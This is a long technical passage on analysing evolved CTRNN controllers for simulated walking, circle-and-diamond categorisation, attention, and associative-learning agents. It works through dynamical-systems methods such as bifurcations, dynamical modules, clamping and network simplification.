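$$\tau\frac{dy}{dt}=-y+6\,\sigma(y-3)-2\varphi.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the angle of the leg in radians, positive when the leg points forwards. When the neuron's output is below one half, the foot is down and the leg pushes backwards. When it is above one half, the foot is up and the leg swings forwards.

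When the leg is clamped at one angle, the neuron receives a constant input of $-2\varphi$. It has two stable states when this input is between $-0.415$ and $0.415$, which means the leg is within about 12° of vertical. If the leg is further forward, only the low-output state exists, and if it is further back, only the high-output state exists.

If the leg is released at 20° forward with the neuron in its low state, the foot is down, so the body moves forwards over it and the leg angle decreases. This raises the neuron's input, and the low equilibrium shifts slowly upwards, from an output of about 0.03 to about 0.21. The neuron's state follows a little behind. At 12° behind vertical, this equilibrium merges with the unstable one and disappears. The only remaining attractor is the high state, far away, and the neuron's state begins to move towards it. The foot stays down until the output passes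 one half, when stance ends.

The foot then lifts, the leg swings forwards, and the input falls. The neuron's state approaches the high equilibrium, which is moving down. When the leg is 12° in front of vertical, that equilibrium disappears too, and the state heads back to the low one. The output drops below one half, the foot comes down, and the next stance begins. Throughout the cycle, the leg's movement shifts the attractor that the state is approaching, and twice per cycle it eliminates that attractor.

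A single neuron cannot oscillate, but the neuron and the leg together have at least two variables, which is enough for a limit cycle. The rhythm therefore comes from the coupled system. If the sensor reading is fixed at zero, the neuron stays in its current state, with the leg at one end of its travel. Reversing the sign of the sensor weight also stops the walker, because swinging the leg forwards then strengthens the signal to keep swinging.

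One can also calculate how changing a parameter will alter the step. Halving the sensor weight doubles the angle at which the equilibrium disappears, from about 12° to about 24°. Below a weight of about 0.8, that angle lies beyond the 30° within which Gallagher and Beer's leg can push. The leg's speed also matters, because the state lingers near where the equilibrium used to be while the leg keeps moving. For a slow leg moving at speed $v$, this delay is proportional to $v^{-1/3}$, so the overshoot, the extra angle the leg covers, is proportional to $v^{2/3}$. An eightfold increase in speed therefore halves the delay and quadruples the overshoot. A series of clamped phase portraits would show the equilibrium disappearing at 12° but would miss the overshoot.

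Evolved reflexes are less tidy than this, but Gallagher and Beer found one that works in much the same way. It controlled a one-legged agent that had to be standing under a falling object when the object landed. Of the network's 22 neurons, 15 received signals from proximity sensors, four were interneurons and three were motor neurons. Each agent was scored by its squared miss distance, averaged over six starting positions. The best agent averaged 1.40 on those six and 9.19 on 2,000 random trials, so on the random trials it typically missed by about three units, with objects ten units wide.

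Gallagher and Beer selectively removed neurons and traced the leg's basic swing mainly to two motor neurons, one for left and one for right, and the leg-angle sensors. Feedback from the sensors switches the pair back and forth between two equilibria, through a range of angles in which more than one stable state exists, as in the one-neuron example. The two halves of the swing take equally long when the foot is up, but not when the agent walks, because the body and the leg have different inertias. Leg angle sets the timing, so a body that is harder to move makes the stance last longer without any change in the network.

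While no object is in view, the leg swings in the air. The foot's motor neuron oscillates slightly, but inhibition from the interneurons keeps it below the threshold at which the foot comes down. An object on the left, for example, activates a sensor there, which turns off an interneuron on the left side. This releases the foot neuron from inhibition, so the foot comes down and the agent takes a step. The interneuron is locked to the leg's rhythm so that the sensor can turn it off only when the leg is swinging left, and the step is therefore always towards the object. The active foot neuron then reactivates the interneuron, which lifts the foot again. Once the object is directly overhead, the central sensor strongly inhibits both swing neurons. The leg keeps swinging, but the foot neuron can no longer reach its threshold, so the agent stays in place.

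This account also explains why the agent sometimes pauses between steps and responds to some objects later than to others. Gallagher and Beer found that only five of the fifteen proximity sensors responded to objects: the central one, the outermost pair and the second pair out from the centre. An object between the two working sensors on one side is invisible until it has fallen far enough to cross the outermost beam. Because they had seen the pauses before they had the explanation, this is weaker support than a successful prediction would be, but it is easy to think of starting positions that would test the explanation.

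Gallagher and Beer describe their analysis as qualitative. They worked from recordings of neural activity and the effects of removing neurons, and did not calculate the switching angles from the weights. Their account generalizes fairly well. In all five agents they evolved, a sensor-driven oscillator swung the leg while interneurons switched it into stepping. The details varied greatly, including which sensors mattered. One agent paced back and forth while it waited because its foot neuron sometimes crossed the threshold with no object in view.

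### Splitting a central rhythm into modules

A central generator is harder to analyse in this way because there is no leg angle to clamp. The states of all its neurons vary during the cycle, so a five-neuron limit cycle is a closed curve in five dimensions. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher simplified the analysis by grouping neurons into dynamical modules. The neurons in a module switch together while their inputs from the rest of the circuit stay roughly constant. This approach works because the neurons do not all switch at once. The circuit stays in nearly stable states for much of its cycle, with most outputs close to 0 or 1, and moves quickly between them. During each transition, the analyst needs to study only the module that is switching, which may be a single neuron. The whole rhythm is a closed chain in which each module destabilizes the next once it has switched.

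The two-neuron circuit with self-weights of 6, cross-weights of 2 and $-2$, and biases of $-4$ and $-2$ shows how this works. A neuron with a self-weight of 6 has only its high state when its input plus bias is above $-2.585$, and only its low state when that total is below $-3.415$. Suppose neuron 2 is on and neuron 1 is off. Neuron 1's total is then $-4+2=-2$, which is above $-2.585$, so it turns on. This lowers neuron 2's total to $-2-2=-4$, which is below $-3.415$, so neuron 2 turns off. Without excitation from neuron 2, neuron 1's total falls to $-4$ and it turns off too. Neuron 2's total then returns to $-2$, and it turns on again. The cycle has four transitions, and only one neuron switches in each.

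If the input stays constant during a transition, its duration is an ordinary integral. For neuron 1 turning on, from its low resting state to an output of one half,

$$T=\tau\int_{-3.88}^{0}\frac{dx}{-x+6\,\sigma(x)-2}\approx 4.5\,\tau.$$

By symmetry, all four transitions take equally long, so the predicted period is about 18 time constants. Integrating the two equations together gives about 22. If neuron 1 held the foot down, the predicted stance would last 9 time constants, but the circuit's would last 11. The prediction is too short because it assumes that each neuron receives its full new input immediately, whereas in the circuit the input builds up gradually and never quite reaches its maximum.

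The method also predicts when the rhythm will fail. Lowering both cross-weights together and re-centring the biases brings the total input closer to the edge of the bistable range, which slows each transition. If outputs were exactly 0 or 1, the rhythm should end at a cross-weight of 0.83. Solving the equilibrium conditions for both neurons together shows that it ends at about 0.92, where stable equilibria appear in the path of the cycle. The approximation therefore predicts the right kind of failure, but at a cross-weight about 10% too low.

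The approximation is better for evolved circuits whose neurons are closer to saturation than these. According to Beer, Chiel and Gallagher, the method accounted quantitatively for the durations of the phases in an evolved walking circuit and predicted the effects of parameter changes. It also identified combinations of changes that leave the dynamics almost unaffected. For example, if two neurons are always on at the same time, strengthening the weight from one and weakening the weight from the other by the same amount leaves their target's total input unchanged, so the steps stay the same.

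This is the strongest of the walking analyses on the test of perturbation, because it predicts the size of the effects of changes that nobody has yet made. It also comes close to passing the test of derivation. The durations follow from the weights, biases and time constants, but in a larger circuit the analyst usually has to watch a simulation first to find out which neurons switch together and in what order. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher also found many circuits in which the grouping changed during a cycle, so a neuron could belong to one module in stance and another in swing.

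The method could divide all of the ten best circuits with three, four and five neurons into modules, despite large differences in their connections. A module does not necessarily have its own function, however. Some one-neuron modules did have an identifiable function, like that of a machine part, but the researchers saw no compelling reason to expect circuits with more interneurons to divide up by function.

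### From rhythm to performance

A controller with the right kind of rhythm may still walk badly. Beer's *Fitness space structure of a neuromechanical system* (2010) examines how walking performance varies across the parameter space of a simple legged agent and how bifurcations in the network shape that variation. For example, if a network without feedback has only stable equilibria, the leg stops after at most one step. Such networks fill large parts of parameter space, which is one reason it helps to start from center-crossing networks.

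Walking can also fail while the neurons are still oscillating. Suppose neuron 2 of the oscillator with self-weights of 4.5 controls the foot, which is down whenever the neuron's output exceeds one half. As $\theta_1$ falls towards $-3.00$, the limit cycle shrinks around a point where that output is about 0.73. Before the cycle vanishes, it becomes too small to take the output below one half, so the foot never leaves the ground. The opposite happens in Gallagher and Beer's object-catching agent while it waits. Its foot neuron oscillates below the threshold, which keeps the foot in the air.

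The other circuit, with self-weights of 6, loses its rhythm differently. Its period grows without limit as the cross-weights approach 0.92, while the size of the oscillation hardly changes. The foot still goes up and down, but stance becomes so long that the leg reaches its 57° limit and the body stops each time. The distance walked therefore falls gradually, even though a bifurcation diagram still shows a limit cycle of nearly the same size. Predicting the score requires the period and range of the motor outputs as well as the mechanics of the leg.

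These are predictions about a very simple simulated body. Gallagher, Beer, Espenschied and Quinn tested evolved controllers on a physical robot in *Applications of evolved locomotion controllers to a hexapod robot* (1996). Controllers evolved in simulation made the six-legged robot walk, even though its legs and motors differed from the simulated ones. This is good evidence that the networks did not depend on quirks of the simulation, but weaker evidence that anyone understood them, since a controller can work on hardware whether or not its mechanism is known. A sharper test would use the analysis to predict what should change on the robot. With slower motors, for instance, a reflexive walker should take longer over each phase and reverse its legs at slightly smaller angles, because there is less overshoot, whereas a central generator should keep its period and take shorter steps.

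Such tests are now easy to run, at least in simulation. Stolting's *Publications & Software* provides code for evolving a single-legged walker with a CTRNN and then perturbing it.

Some roboticists who wanted controllers they could analyse have designed them rather than evolved them. Manoonpong, Pasemann and Wörgötter, in *Sensor-Driven Neural Control for Omnidirectional Locomotion and Versatile Reactive Behaviors*, considered most earlier controllers for walking machines, including evolved ones, too complex for detailed mathematical analysis. They built theirs from separate modules, with a simple oscillator for the basic rhythm and other small networks to regulate speed and switch the phase of the legs. Von Twickel (2012) instead evolved smaller networks, and obtained very simple single-leg controllers that exploit the properties of the body and its surroundings. A network with so few neurons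 is easier to analyse, but explaining its behaviour depends more on understanding the leg and the ground.

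## Case analysis of an agent that tells circles from diamonds

Unlike a walking controller, which repeats one movement, a controller that has to choose between two responses makes its choice once per trial, and its behaviour may not show when. Beer set such a task in *Toward the Evolution of Dynamical Neural Networks for Minimally Cognitive Behavior* (1996). Minimally cognitive behaviour is the simplest behaviour that raises questions of interest to cognitive science. Here it was catching falling circles and avoiding falling diamonds. Beer evolved agents that could do this but did not yet analyse how. He ended by asking whether such an agent contained a circle detector or a diamond detector, and whether it used representations at all.

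In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Fitzpatrick took up these questions by evolving a new agent from Beer's description. Beer (2003) analysed one of his own agents at much greater length in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, starting with its behaviour and ending with individual neurons.

### The task and the network

In Fitzpatrick's version, the agent is a disc 30 units wide that slides left and right along the floor of a space 400 units wide and 275 high. One object falls from the top, either a circle with a diameter of 30 or a diamond with sides of 30. The agent senses it with seven rays that fan out upwards. When the object interrupts a ray, that ray's sensor reading depends on the object's distance. The outermost rays point 30° to either side of vertical, so this agent has a wider view than later agents from Beer's laboratory, whose rays cover 30°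 in total.

The network has 14 neurons. Seven sensory neurons, one for each ray, feed five interneurons, which all connect to one another and feed two motor neurons. The difference between the two motor neurons' outputs sets the agent's velocity. All the neurons follow the CTRNN equation, with an added gain that sets how steep each neuron's sigmoid is.

The left half of the network mirrors the right half, which cuts the number of independent weights from 70 to 36. The symmetry also makes it possible to work out something about steering from the wiring alone. Number the interneurons 1 to 5 from left to right, and let $o_i$ be the output of interneuron $i$ and $w_{iL}$ and $w_{iR}$ its weights to the left and right motor neurons. Mirror symmetry means that $w_{1L}=w_{5R}$, $w_{2L}=w_{4R}$ and so on. Subtracting one motor neuron's equation from the other's then gives, for the difference $z=y_L-y_R$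 between their states,

$$\tau\frac{dz}{dt}=-z+(w_{1L}-w_{1R})(o_1-o_5)+(w_{2L}-w_{2R})(o_2-o_4).$$

The sign of $z$ determines which way the agent moves. Interneuron 3 does not appear in $z$ because its weights to the two motor neurons are equal, so it can affect steering only through the other four interneurons.

If an object falls from directly above, both halves of the network receive the same input. If they also start in the same state, $z$ stays at zero and the agent never moves. Fitzpatrick points out that the simulation contains no noise, so nothing can disturb this symmetry. Standing still is the right response to a circle, but it always fails with a diamond.

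### Behavioural tests and the cue of width

Beer's 2003 analysis began with the kind of measurements psychologists make on people and animals. The agent first moved to bring the object near the centre of its view, whatever the object's shape. It then scanned the object by moving from side to side beneath it, and finally either settled under it or moved away. Beer also dropped objects with shapes between a circle and a diamond. The agent's response changed from catching to avoidance over a narrow range of these shapes, a pattern psychologists call categorical perception.

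A sharp boundary does not show which property of the object the agent responds to. Beer suggested in 1996 that the agents might distinguish smooth objects from pointed ones, but they could also be responding to width. A diamond with sides of 30 measures $30\sqrt2\approx42.4$ from corner to corner, which makes it wider than the circle. Intermediate shapes therefore widen from circle to diamond unless the experimenter corrects for it.

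Fitzpatrick separated the effects of shape and width by changing the sizes of the objects. The agent treated a circle 42.4 units wide as a diamond, and a diamond shrunk to a width of 30 as a circle. It approached objects of either shape if they were roughly 20 to 30 units wide and moved away from narrower and wider ones. Every agent Fitzpatrick evolved on the original task relied on width in some way. Fitzpatrick thought Beer's 1996 agent probably did too, though a separate evolutionary run could have found a different strategy.

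To find out how the agent measured width, Fitzpatrick made one of the seven sensors respond as if the object had the opposite shape, while the other six responded to the real one. This changed the sensor's reading only where shape made a difference, whereas blinding the sensor would also have disturbed the agent's approach. The two sensors that mattered were the rightmost and the one just left of centre when the object started on the agent's right, and their mirror images when it started on the left.

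As the agent moved under a diamond, the periods in which these two sensors were active overlapped. With a circle there was a gap between them. Simple geometry explains the difference. Suppose the two rays are a distance $s$ apart at the object's height, and an object of width $w$ passes across them at relative speed $v$. The time between leaving one ray and reaching the other is

$$\frac{s-w}{v}.$$

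If $s$ is 36, for example, a circle leaves a gap of $6/v$, while a diamond interrupts both rays at once for a time of $6.4/v$. Fitzpatrick could produce anything from full attraction to full repulsion by varying the gap artificially. Replacing the distance readings with an on/off signal made the agent slightly less efficient at catching but did not otherwise change its behaviour.

The measurement depends on the agent's movement, because $s$ grows with the object's height above the agent. A rule based solely on whether the signals overlap would distinguish the two widths only when $s$ is between 30 and 42.4. If the rays spread from a single point, the greatest height at which the rule works is 1.41 times the smallest. The agent must therefore pass under the object at about the right time, although Fitzpatrick found that it could tolerate some error in the width it measured.

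Agents without the width cue had more trouble. When Fitzpatrick gave the circles and diamonds equal widths, the best agent turned the right way in the end but was not robust. It arrived at a set distance from the object at a set time, then drifted towards or away from it depending on small differences in the sensor readings. Fitzpatrick had more success with a task that involved catching circles that fell straight and avoiding circles that wriggled. That agent also closed in first, and responded to the wriggle once the object had fallen far enough for the wriggle to be easy to detect.

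### The moment of commitment

Both researchers swapped one shape for the other in mid-fall to test when the agent commits to a response. An early swap made the agent respond to the new shape, and a late one had no effect. In Fitzpatrick's agent, the critical period was between about time steps 50 and 100 in a run of about 300. After that, the agent ignored the swap even though the object was in full view and most of the run remained, so lack of time cannot be the reason.

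The simulation is deterministic, so commitment can be defined exactly. For a given shape, the state of the neurons and the position of the object determine whether the trial will end in a catch or an escape. The possible states therefore divide into a set that leads to a catch and a set that leads to an escape, and the division is different for circles and diamonds. The agent is uncommitted while its current state would lead to different outcomes for the two shapes, and committed once the outcome would be the same for either. These sets resemble basins of attraction, but they depend on what happens before the object lands, and the network may not come to rest by then.

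Clark, a philosopher commenting on Beer's paper, says in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action* that this point came very near the moment of action in Beer's agent. He objects that people often make a firm decision and then change it, so irreversible commitment may be too strict a criterion for a decision. However, it has the advantage of being measurable in an agent whose only judgements are its movements.

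### The coupled system

Beer next treated the network, body and falling object as one dynamical system. It has sixteen variables: fourteen neural states, the object's height, and its horizontal offset from the agent. Shape is a parameter, so circles and diamonds produce different flows through the same sixteen-dimensional space.

A sixteen-dimensional space can't be visualized directly, so Beer projected the trajectories onto three dimensions. According to Clark, the axes were the object's height, its horizontal offset, and the output of one of the five interneurons, which Beer numbered 9. Height and offset give only the object's position, and two trials can pass through the same position but end differently if the neurons are in different states. The neural axis can separate such trials. The projection also shows how part of the environment, part of the body's situation and part of the network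 change together.

The projection omits thirteen variables, so trajectories that seem to meet in it may be far apart in the full space. The choice of which neuron to plot also depends on the analyst's judgement, since Clark describes the method as allowing any combination of variables that the theorist suspects will be useful. The projection shows when the trajectories for circles and diamonds separate in simulated trials, but it does not explain why they do.

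### Taking agent and environment apart

To explain the separation, Beer divided the coupled system into two subsystems, the agent and its environment. The environment affects the agent through seven sensor readings, which for a given shape depend only on the object's height and offset. An analyst can therefore hold the object at one position, let the network settle, record the velocity at which the agent would then move, and repeat this at other positions. This produces one map of steady-state velocities for circles and another for diamonds. The agent tends to centre itself where the velocity arrows on the map point towards the object and to escape where they point away.

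In a real trial the object keeps falling and the agent keeps moving, so the network has no time to settle. Beer compared the maps with the actual trajectories to see what this lag contributes. A much simpler model than the evolved agent shows why it matters. Let $x$ be the object's offset from the agent and $u$ the agent's velocity, and suppose that the velocity approaches $kx$ with time constant $\tau$:

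$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-u, \qquad \tau\frac{du}{dt}=-u+kx.$$

The offset changes at rates $\lambda$ that satisfy $\tau\lambda^2+\lambda+k=0$, which gives

$$\lambda=\frac{-1\pm\sqrt{1-4k\tau}}{2\tau}.$$

When $k$ is positive, the steady-state velocity always points towards the object. If $k\tau$ is at most $1/4$, the agent approaches without oscillating. If $k\tau$ is larger, the agent repeatedly overshoots and turns back. When $k\tau=1$, each swing takes it about 16% as far from the object as the one before. Side-to-side scanning can therefore come from lag alone, without any rhythm inside the network. A steady-state map would give $k$ but not $\tau$, so it could not predict the scanning by itself. When $k$ is negative, one of the two rates is positive, and the agent almost always moves away.

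As with the reflexive walker, the behaviour comes from the coupled system rather than from either subsystem alone. Beer wrote that, in this sense, the network "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds". Clark quotes him as adding that the distinction arises only when the network is in its body and in the environment where it evolved.

In the final stage of his analysis, Beer examined the properties of the neurons that produce the agent's side of this interaction. He calculated the steady-state maps from the network's parameters, measured the category boundary and the moment of commitment, and recorded the trajectories from simulated trials. Linking the neurons to the maps explains how the network produces a tendency to approach or retreat at each position, but finding the outcome of a trial still requires running the coupled system forward in time.

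### The search for detectors

Beer's question about detectors can be tested directly by looking for a neuron whose activity differs between circles and diamonds and then checking whether it controls the response. Fitzpatrick found no such neuron in the main agent. During the critical period, the interneurons behaved very similarly for both shapes, with only small differences. The activities of all five correlated with the object's width, which is not surprising in a network where every sensory neuron feeds every interneuron and the interneurons all feed one another. Several methods of reducing the five activities to fewer dimensions also failed to produce a convenient signal for shape. Large differences appeared only later, and Fitzpatrick traced these to whether the agent was near the object or far from it, which means they were a consequence of the agent's choice.

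Correlation could not single out a neuron, so Fitzpatrick briefly "kicked" each of the five interneurons at different times as a diamond fell. Kicks to three of them had little effect at any time. Kicks to interneurons 2 and 5 could make the agent catch the diamond, but only during a limited period that closely matched the one from the shape-swapping test. When the object started on the other side, kicks to interneurons 4 and 1 had this effect instead, as the symmetry requires.

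In the steering equation, interneurons 1 and 5 have equal and opposite effects on the motor neurons, and so do 2 and 4. If the kicks had worked only by turning the agent, a kick to interneuron 1 should have been as effective as an equal change in the output of interneuron 5. Either the choice depends on how the interneurons affect one another, or some of them were so deep in saturation that the kick hardly altered their output. Fitzpatrick's results do not show which explanation is correct. Finding out would require tracing the weights through the recurrent part of the network, which Fitzpatrick found too difficult to do directly.

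Fitzpatrick concluded that the agent had no representation of shape in the conventional sense. The states of two neurons mattered briefly, the same neurons meant something different earlier and later, and different neurons took over their role when the object came from the other side. But this conclusion does not cover every agent that can do the task. In a footnote, Fitzpatrick mentions another evolved agent in which one neuron was high for diamonds and low for circles. That neuron was a shape detector by the usual test of correlation, though this does not establish that it controlled the response.

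The task may also require less of the network than it seems to. Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, found that agents with no internal states could perform well on it. Such an agent's velocity depends only on its current sensor readings, but its position carries information forward in time. If the agent moves slightly further to one side in response to wide objects than to narrow ones, its later readings will differ, and the difference can grow. When Mirolli modified the task to make it harder to solve without internal states, the agents' internal states did qualify as representations, which Mirolli defined as states that stand in for something else. The absence of a detector in the original task is therefore weak evidence about tasks that require memory.

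Fitzpatrick's account does well when tested by perturbation, predicting how the agent will respond to objects of new sizes, altered gaps between sensor signals and badly timed kicks. The cue also generalized across that set of agents. The account does not extend to the network's weights, whereas Beer tries to connect behaviour, coupled dynamics and neurons in a single agent.

### Agents with memory and selective attention

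In the 2002 talk, Beer suggested that behaviour interests cognitive scientists more as it depends less on what the agent is currently sensing. He had already moved in this direction with Andrew Slocum and Douglas Downey in *Further Experiments in the Evolution of Minimally Cognitive Behavior* (2000), which describes agents evolved for tasks that included short-term memory and selective attention. In the attention task, two objects fall at once and the agent has to catch both. It must catch the faster one first without being distracted by the other, and it may lose sight of the second object while catching the first.

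Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer, in *May We Have Your Attention* (2004), set out to analyse agents for this task as Beer had analysed the circle-catcher, but found that they first had to understand the task. Their agents had nine rays, two motor neurons and an even number of interneurons from zero to 12. They ran evolution 16 times for each number of interneurons. They expected a task requiring both memory and attention to need a fairly large network, but the best agent with two interneurons scored as well as the best with ten or twelve. Only agents with no interneurons had a clearly lower best score. The average scores suggested that good small networks were harder to evolve.

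This was because the trials varied greatly in difficulty. Goldenberg and colleagues generated 100,000 random trials and sorted them by what the agent had to do in each. The groups overlap, so their shares do not add up to 100%.

| Type of trial | Share of random trials |
|---|---|
| Both objects land on the agent if it stands still | 5.2% |
| Reacting to the objects in view is enough | 31% |
| The object that starts further away lands first | 48% |
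| The second object is out of sight when the agent catches the first | 39% |
| The objects overlap or cross horizontally | 58.6% |
| The faster object passes the slower one while the agent can't see both | 0.099% |

An agent can often succeed in a trial without the ability the trial was meant to test. For example, when the second object is out of sight, an agent with no memory of the object's position could keep moving in the same direction after the first catch and succeed in 78% of such trials.

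The best agent, with ten interneurons, caught both objects in 99% of all trials. But in the rarest group, where one object passes the other unseen, it caught both only 20% of the time. It apparently went for the closer object whenever it could not keep both in view, so it usually missed the one that landed first. The failures in this group make up only about 0.08% of all trials, so selection on the average score would do little to reduce them. A different agent, with only four interneurons, caught both objects in 89% of these trials but in only 92% of trials overall. Analyzing the dynamics of one agent would therefore explain different strengths and weaknesses than analyzing the other.

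Goldenberg and colleagues used these results to change the evolutionary procedure, presenting the harder kinds of trial more often so that agents would generalize better. Their analysis covers the task and behaviour, and they regarded it as necessary preparation for a dynamical analysis of the neurons.

Ward and Ward, in *Conflict Monitoring in a Dynamical Agent*, analyzed the network of a similar agent in more detail. They evolved agents with the connection pattern that Slocum, Downey and Beer had used, with seven sensory neurons, eight interneurons and two motor neurons. When they reproduced the original attention experiment, removing the second object raised the agent's average miss on the first from 7 to 22. The supposed distraction had been giving the agent useful information about where the first object would be. Ward and Ward therefore designed trials in which the position of one object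 did not predict the position of the other. In 500 random trials, their best agent always caught the first object and missed the second 36 times.

In this agent the motor neurons connect to themselves and to each other, with weights that Ward and Ward call $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With outputs $M_L$ and $M_R$, and total inputs $I_L$ and $I_R$ from the rest of the network, the difference between the motor states follows

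$$\tau\frac{dz}{dt}=-z+(\alpha-\beta)(M_L-M_R)+(I_L-I_R).$$

This looks like the equation of a single neuron with self-weight $\alpha-\beta$, although $M_L-M_R$ depends on both motor states, not just their difference. In the evolved agent, $\alpha-\beta$ was negative, so the motor neurons tended to oppose the movement they were producing.

Ward and Ward looked for conflict between the two objects at moments when the right-hand side was furthest from zero. The right-hand side equals $\tau\,dz/dt$, so these are the moments when the balance between the motor neurons is changing fastest. They also tested whether the objects were competing by hiding the second object from the sensors, since fast change alone would not show competition. The agent normally hesitated for about 35 time steps after the first catch before moving towards the second object. Hiding the second object during the 15 steps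 before the largest peak shortened the hesitation significantly, whereas hiding it only after the peak made a marginal difference.

They then looked for a neuron that monitored conflict and found none. At one turning point the output of one interneuron fell from 0.95 to 0.01 while the others stayed the same. At another a different interneuron switched off, and at two others no interneuron did. They derived the steering equation directly from the weights, but identified the times of conflict and the changes in the interneurons from recordings. The analysis explains how competing inputs combine at the motor neurons better than it explains how the interneurons produce those inputs.

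### An agent that learns an association

Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) studied a longer-lasting form of memory in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*. Their agents encountered two smells and two kinds of food, one edible and one inedible. At any time, each smell was paired with one kind of food, but the pairing reversed unpredictably during an agent's life. The agent had to open its mouth for the edible food and keep it closed for the inedible food, using positive and negative reinforcement signals to detect the reversals.

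The first smell means "open" under one pairing and "stay closed" under the other. If both pairings are equally common, the smell alone gives no information about the right response, so the agent has to keep a record of which pairing is in force. The network's weights are fixed during the agent's life, so it can only keep that record in the states of its neurons.

Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved circuits with up to six neurons and concentrated on the simplest successful ones, which had three neurons and therefore a state space that can be drawn without a projection. They held each input constant, for instance by presenting a smell that never went away, and mapped the attractors and their basins. Then they let the inputs vary normally and recorded the state at the end of every smell and every reinforcement signal. The recorded states fell into separate clusters.

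The circuit can be described as a finite state machine, which moves between a fixed number of states according to its inputs. Each cluster is a state, and each input moves the circuit from one cluster to another. The machine had two cycles, one for each pairing of smell and food. While the pairing stayed the same, the circuit went round one cycle and responded correctly. After a reversal, negative reinforcement moved it to the other cycle. The circuit did not have to reach an attractor at any of these steps, and waiting to settle could have slowed its response to the next signal.

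The machine compactly describes how the circuit learns, in terms that also describe what the task requires. The phase portraits are derived from the circuit's parameters, while the machine's states come from grouping recorded trajectories, so the machine is reliable near the states that the trials visited. If a disturbance pushed the neurons to a state between the clusters, one would have to follow the trajectory in the phase portraits to find out which pairing the agent would act on next.

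## Experiments that ablate, clamp or simplify an evolved network

Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer could draw the phase portraits of their learning circuit because they held each input constant. A behaving agent's input rarely stays constant for long, so these portraits describe the network under artificial conditions. Deleting neurons or putting the network in a simpler body also creates artificial conditions. Each intervention makes the network easier to study but can change the mechanism that the analyst wants to explain.

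### Clamping the input

To clamp an agent's sensor, the experimenter disconnects it from the surroundings and feeds the network a series of fixed readings. At each reading, they can solve for the equilibria and run the network from many starting states to find any limit cycles. The experimenter then runs the agent normally, records its sensor readings and neural states, and compares each state with the attractor for the reading at that moment. If the states stay close to these attractors, a quasi-static description, which treats the network as always being at its current attractor, is adequate.

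For a single neuron, one can estimate the gap in advance. As the input $I$ changes, the attractor moves, and the state trails behind it by about

$$\frac{\tau\,dI/dt}{\left(1-w\,\sigma'(x)\right)^2}.$$

When the neuron with self-weight 6 and bias $-3$ is in its lower state and its input rises from 0 to 0.3, the attractor moves from 0.42 to 1.04. If the input rises by 0.001 per time constant, the state trails the attractor by only about 0.003 at the start and 0.008 at the end, so the clamped portraits describe the neuron well. The denominator shrinks to zero at an input of 0.415, where the attractor disappears, so close to a bifurcation even a very slow input changes too fast for the state to keep up.

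With its input clamped at 1, the neuron has only its upper attractor, and with its input clamped at $-1$ it has only its lower one. If the input alternates between these values and each lasts 20 time constants, the neuron switches on and off in every cycle regardless of its starting state, as the two portraits predict. Its output passes one half about 4.5 time constants after each change. If each value lasts only two time constants, the neuron never switches. When it starts at the lower attractor, its output settles into a small oscillation between about 0.03 and 0.17, and when it starts at the upper attractor, its output oscillates between 0.83 and 0.97. Which oscillation occurs depends on the starting state, although neither portrait has two attractors. For an input this fast, a better guide is the portrait at the average input, zero, where the neuron is bistable.

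Dunn (2006), in *A Novel Neural Network Analysis Method Applied to Biological Neural Networks*, used clamping where the input changes slowly. The networks steered a simulated nematode towards a target concentration of a chemical. Dunn tuned them by simulated annealing, a random search that accepts bad changes less often as it proceeds, rather than by evolution. In some of them, a "trap" neuron kept the worm near the target. Dunn worked out this neuron's equilibria at each position and found that it switched on close to the target but switched off only further away, which makes the target region easier to enter than to leave. This hysteresis comes from a strong excitatory self-connection. The explanation follows from the neuron's parameters but assumes that the worm moves slowly, since a fast worm would overshoot both switching points.

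### Simplifying the network and its surroundings

The easiest simplification is to remove neurons that do nothing. In 84% of Dunn's 50 networks for this task, one neuron was inactive. Some active neurons might also have had no effect on behaviour, so Dunn forced each of these fully on or fully off and watched what the network did. These neurons have no natural resting level, and Dunn considered this a more robust test than fixing them at a chosen value.

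Another way to simplify a network is to remove its weak connections. *Evolutionary Network Minimization*, by Ganon, Keinan and Ruppin, does this during evolution by adding a step to the genetic algorithm that irreversibly eliminates small weights. Selection then continues on the pruned networks. Deleting small weights after evolution is riskier, because a weight's size does not determine its importance. For example, a neuron with self-weight 6 and bias $-2.65$ can stay off indefinitely. A connection of weight 0.1 from a neuron that is on raises its total input to about $-2.55$. This forces it on, because the off state disappears above $-2.585$.

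If one neuron is much faster than the others, it reaches its steady state before they have moved far. One can then set its rate of change to zero and replace its differential equation with

$$y_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\sigma(y_j+\theta_j)+I_i.$$

This removes a dimension from the state space, but it can also remove a rhythm. Suppose neuron 1 has a self-weight of 6 and a bias of $-5$, and neuron 2 has no self-connection and a bias of 2. Neuron 2 excites neuron 1 with weight 4, and neuron 1 inhibits neuron 2 with weight $-4$. The only equilibrium has both outputs at one half, and it is unstable when

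$$\frac{0.5}{\tau_1}-\frac{1}{\tau_2}>0,$$

that is, when neuron 2 is more than twice as slow as neuron 1. If neuron 2 is ten times faster than neuron 1, the full circuit settles at the equilibrium, and so does the reduced one. If it is three times slower, the full circuit oscillates, whereas the reduced circuit has one variable and cannot. Both versions have exactly the same equilibrium, so comparing equilibria would not reveal the mistake.

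Replacing a saturated neuron with a constant is safer because the error is bounded. If the neuron's output stays between 0.95 and 1 and its connection to a target neuron has a weight of 4, treating the output as 0.975 changes the target's input by at most 0.1. This change is harmless unless the target is within 0.1 of a bifurcation.

Analysts also simplify the agent's body, as with the one-legged insect, or its sensory input. Fitzpatrick gave the circle-catching agent on/off signals instead of distances, and its behaviour hardly changed. This is good evidence that the agent's choice did not depend on the exact distances.

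One can check a simplified agent by running it and the original from the same starting states, including some not used to choose the simplification, and comparing their movements trial by trial. An average score can miss differences in behavior. If a simplified version of Goldenberg and colleagues' best agent could no longer catch both objects when one passed the other unseen, it would succeed in just 0.02% fewer trials. Applying the same disturbance to both agents is also useful, because two systems can match in normal operation and fail differently.

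### Extracting motifs from recurrent networks

Dunn's main method is to simplify each neuron separately and then look for combinations that recur in different networks. The first step is to fit a small model that relates the network's sensory input to one neuron's output. In this model, a sigmoid gives the neuron's steady output for each constant input, and a filter makes the output approach that value at a certain rate. The comparison uses the sigmoid's steepness and midpoint and the filter's rate. Dunn tested the fitted models on simulated-worm inputs that had not been used in the fitting, and most still matched the neurons.

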